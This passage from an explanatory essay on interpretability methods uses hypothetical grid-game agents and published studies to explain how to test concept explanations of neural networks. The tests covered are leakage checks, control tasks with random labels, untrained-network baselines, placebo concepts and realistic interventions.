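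But a drop in performance after rounding doesn't prove leakage, because rounding also removes genuine uncertainty. An agent that gives a distant door a 60% chance of being locked might sensibly walk closer before deciding. If we round its belief to "yes", it may go for the key at once and do worse, even though the 60% carried no information beyond its belief about the door.

For this door, we also know how well an agent could do with the named concepts alone, which researchers rarely know about a real task. With only "locked", the best possible score is 75%, so the perfect scores of B and C already show that they get information from somewhere else. *Measuring What Matters* offers image tasks in which researchers can do the same calculation. It generates pictures from a set of 7,680 fictional robots, and researchers set the rule by which nine body parts determine a robot's type. They can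 then hide a concept that matters, or replace the pictures with a table of true concept values, which rules out errors in detecting the concepts. None of the agent studies described so far is as controlled, although a grid game with a door and a key would be easy to build.

### Random labels for a probe

The four agents display their beliefs, but in an ordinary network a researcher has to use a probe to find the concept "locked". The probe might succeed because it has learned the task itself and relies little on the network's internal variables.

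Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar connects a word to its random tag, so the probe has to memorise the list. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

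selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is only slightly more accurate than the linear one on real tags, at 97.3% against 97.2%, but it is much better at memorising random tags. Its accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. On a second task, finding which word each word depends on in a sentence, one probe scored slightly higher with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

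The control can also change which part of a network looks most informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

In a grid game, one could give every square of the map a random label and train the probe to predict that label from the network's activity when the agent stands on the square. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as it learns "locked", it may have only learned to identify each square and memorised which doors were locked in training.

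Which labels to randomise depends on the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a language model's reasoning will succeed when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results outperformed this control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

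Probing an agent requires the same precaution with time. If doors tend to get unlocked as an episode goes on, a probe for "locked" may be detecting only how much time has passed. Shuffling the labels among observations from the same time step would show whether the probe detects anything more.

Critics doubt that the random control task is a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorising, unlike in ordinary language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone, since the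 network's activity may also make them easier to learn.

Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents selectivity as a standard baseline and takes a high value to mean that the network genuinely encodes the property. The strongest conclusion this allows is that the information is present. B's unused belief would pass this test easily, because a very simple probe can read "locked" from a variable that is always right.

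### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that predicted the emotional situations, because the analysis did not correct for the many comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and that researchers should test a method on a network known to contain no relevant mechanism.

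The paper's example is BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes on every layer of the trained model distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. The researchers then gave BERT random weights 100 times and trained new probes on each copy. On the film reviews, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the untrained copies, though the later layers came closer. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did significantly better than the untrained copies.

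The test itself needs little mathematics. If B is the number of untrained copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is just enough to reach the usual 5% threshold.

Probes can do well on untrained networks because random weights preserve most of the information in the input. If an agent's observation shows the lock, a probe can find it in almost any network that receives the observation. The comparison with the raw board in the Sokoban research guards against much the same error, which is to mistake information in the input for something the network learned. When the test is applied to agents, the untrained copies should receive recordings of what the trained agent saw, because they would see different doors if they acted for themselves.

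If probes work just as well on untrained copies of the agent, the researcher can no longer claim that training produced the representation, but the agent may still use it. A's policy depends entirely on whether the door is locked, and if the lock is in plain view, a probe might read its state just as accurately from an untrained copy of A. If a probe is more accurate on the trained agent than on every untrained copy, it has found something that training added, but that information may not affect the agent's action. The explanation may also be only one of several that fit the network equally well.

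### Concepts that should not matter

A similar control for a concept model replaces its concepts with meaningless ones and measures how much worse the model does. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random concepts did nearly as well as named ones on images, and that a small number of them can be enough. Suppose a network has 512 units, but all their activity comes from just two quantities, u and v. Two random sums might be 3u + v and u − 2v. Anyone who knows both results can solve for u and v, and so recover the activity of all 512 units. The number of concepts needed depends on the number of independent quantities behind the activity, which may be far smaller than the number of units.

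A model can classify images correctly even when its concept names are meaningless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept name with random text and had an automatic system label the images again. VLG-CBM, an existing method, could still classify images correctly from only one or two of these concepts. It assigns each concept to particular classes before labelling, so the labels reveal the class even if the text means nothing.

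Design alone does not prevent a model from predicting accurately with meaningless concepts. Wang and Paschke gave random concepts to their tree of small concept layers. The tree gained less accuracy from them than a single flat layer did, but it still classified 75% of photographs from ten classes correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, describe their explanations as faithful "by construction" because each class's score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. This guarantees that the score depends on the concept variables, but not that the variables represent the concepts they are named after. One training setting controls how closely the model must reproduce the predictions of CLIP, the model it explains. Raising it from 1 to 100 increased accuracy on familiar classes only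 from 69.9% to 70.6%, and unrelated concepts began to appear in the explanations even though the scores were still exact sums.

A researcher can also leave the real concepts in place and add one that should do nothing, which for the agents at the door might be "the floor is blue". If overwriting it changes what the agent does, something is wrong with the concept or with the method of measuring its effect. The placebo that Rountree and colleagues added to their aircraft model kept 28.2% of the measured effect even with their causal training conditions. The share was 36.2% in a larger version trained with those conditions and 34.6% in the driving game.

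With the placebo included, the aircraft has five concepts and the car has four, so equal shares would be 20% and 25%. The placebo's average share was larger than this in all three cases, even after training designed to prevent it. Information probably leaked through the unlabelled direction of the placebo's vector, as if C stored the key's distance in the decimals of "the floor is blue".

Scores that measure only the concept variables will not reveal the problem. CW-Net, the earlier aircraft model, scored 0.998 out of 1 for disentanglement, which measures whether each internal variable predicts just one concept. Yet the concepts that were present accounted for only half of the measured effect on the controls.

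### Edits within the normal range

Overwriting a concept is informative only if the action rule can respond sensibly to the new value. C has never received 0.85, the average of its two values for a locked door. Its response to 0.85 depends on where its rule's cutoff happens to fall, so we learn little from it about how C treats locked doors.

Removing a concept by setting it to zero can also mislead because it can increase the weight of the remaining concepts. The action rule of Rountree and colleagues gives each concept a positive score and weights it by its share of the total. A concept set to zero still has a score of 1. If two concepts each have a score of 3, each gets half the weight. Setting one to zero raises the other's weight to 3/(3 + 1), or three quarters, so part of the change in output comes from the remaining concept's greater weight.

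They therefore measured effects using replacement values from similar moments in real flights. They also swapped "climb" and "dive" together, so that the aircraft was never climbing and diving at once. For birds, they had to set attributes to "absent" instead, because each species has a fixed set of the 112 attributes and too few photographs differ in only one attribute.

Taking the replacement value from a similar situation keeps the edit realistic but also carries over the leaked information. Suppose the door is unlocked and the key is near, and we want C to treat the door as locked. If we take the value from a moment when the door was locked and the key was also near, we insert 0.95 and C fetches the key, as D would. If we take it from any locked door at random, we insert 0.75 half the time, and C then takes the long way round even though the key is near. A careful study would use both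 kinds of replacement and compare the results.

### Results that would refute an explanation

Each of these tests checks one assumption behind the claim that an agent acted for the reason it displays.

| Assumption | Test | Result that counts against the explanation | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variable tracks what its name describes | Compare it with the truth where familiar clues mislead | "Locked" follows the door's colour | Whether the action uses it |
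| The variable carries nothing else | Measure leakage, or round to yes or no | "Locked" reveals where the key is, or success falls | Leaks of facts that nobody measured |
| The probe did not learn the task by itself | Train it on random labels | It learns them almost as well | Whether the action uses the property |
| Training produced the representation | Probe untrained copies of the network | They score as well | Whether the action uses it |
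| The concepts' meaning matters | Use random concepts, or add an irrelevant one | They do as much as the real ones | Whether the action rule uses the real ones as their names suggest |
| The action depends on the concept | Overwrite it with values that normally occur | The action stays the same, or changes in a way that does not fit the name | What else the action depends on |
| The displayed concepts are enough to account for the action | Have people predict the action from them in new situations | People often predict the wrong action | Whether the concepts produced the action |

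An explanation can fail the test in one row and still hold in a narrower form. C fails the second and last tests, but its belief still explains why it stayed out of a locked room. B fails the sixth, so even a narrower claim that its belief is a reason doesn't hold. McDermott's renaming test is useful before any of these, because the researcher has to write down what the variable is supposed to do without relying on its name.

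The results also depend heavily on which situations are tested. Suppose the key was near every time the door was locked. A would choose the best action 100% of the time. C would output 0.95 for every locked door, so its variable would carry no extra information about the key and rounding would do no harm. A reader could predict all four agents perfectly. Flipping the belief to an ordinary value would still expose B, but A, C and D would give identical results until someone tested them at a locked door with the key far away.
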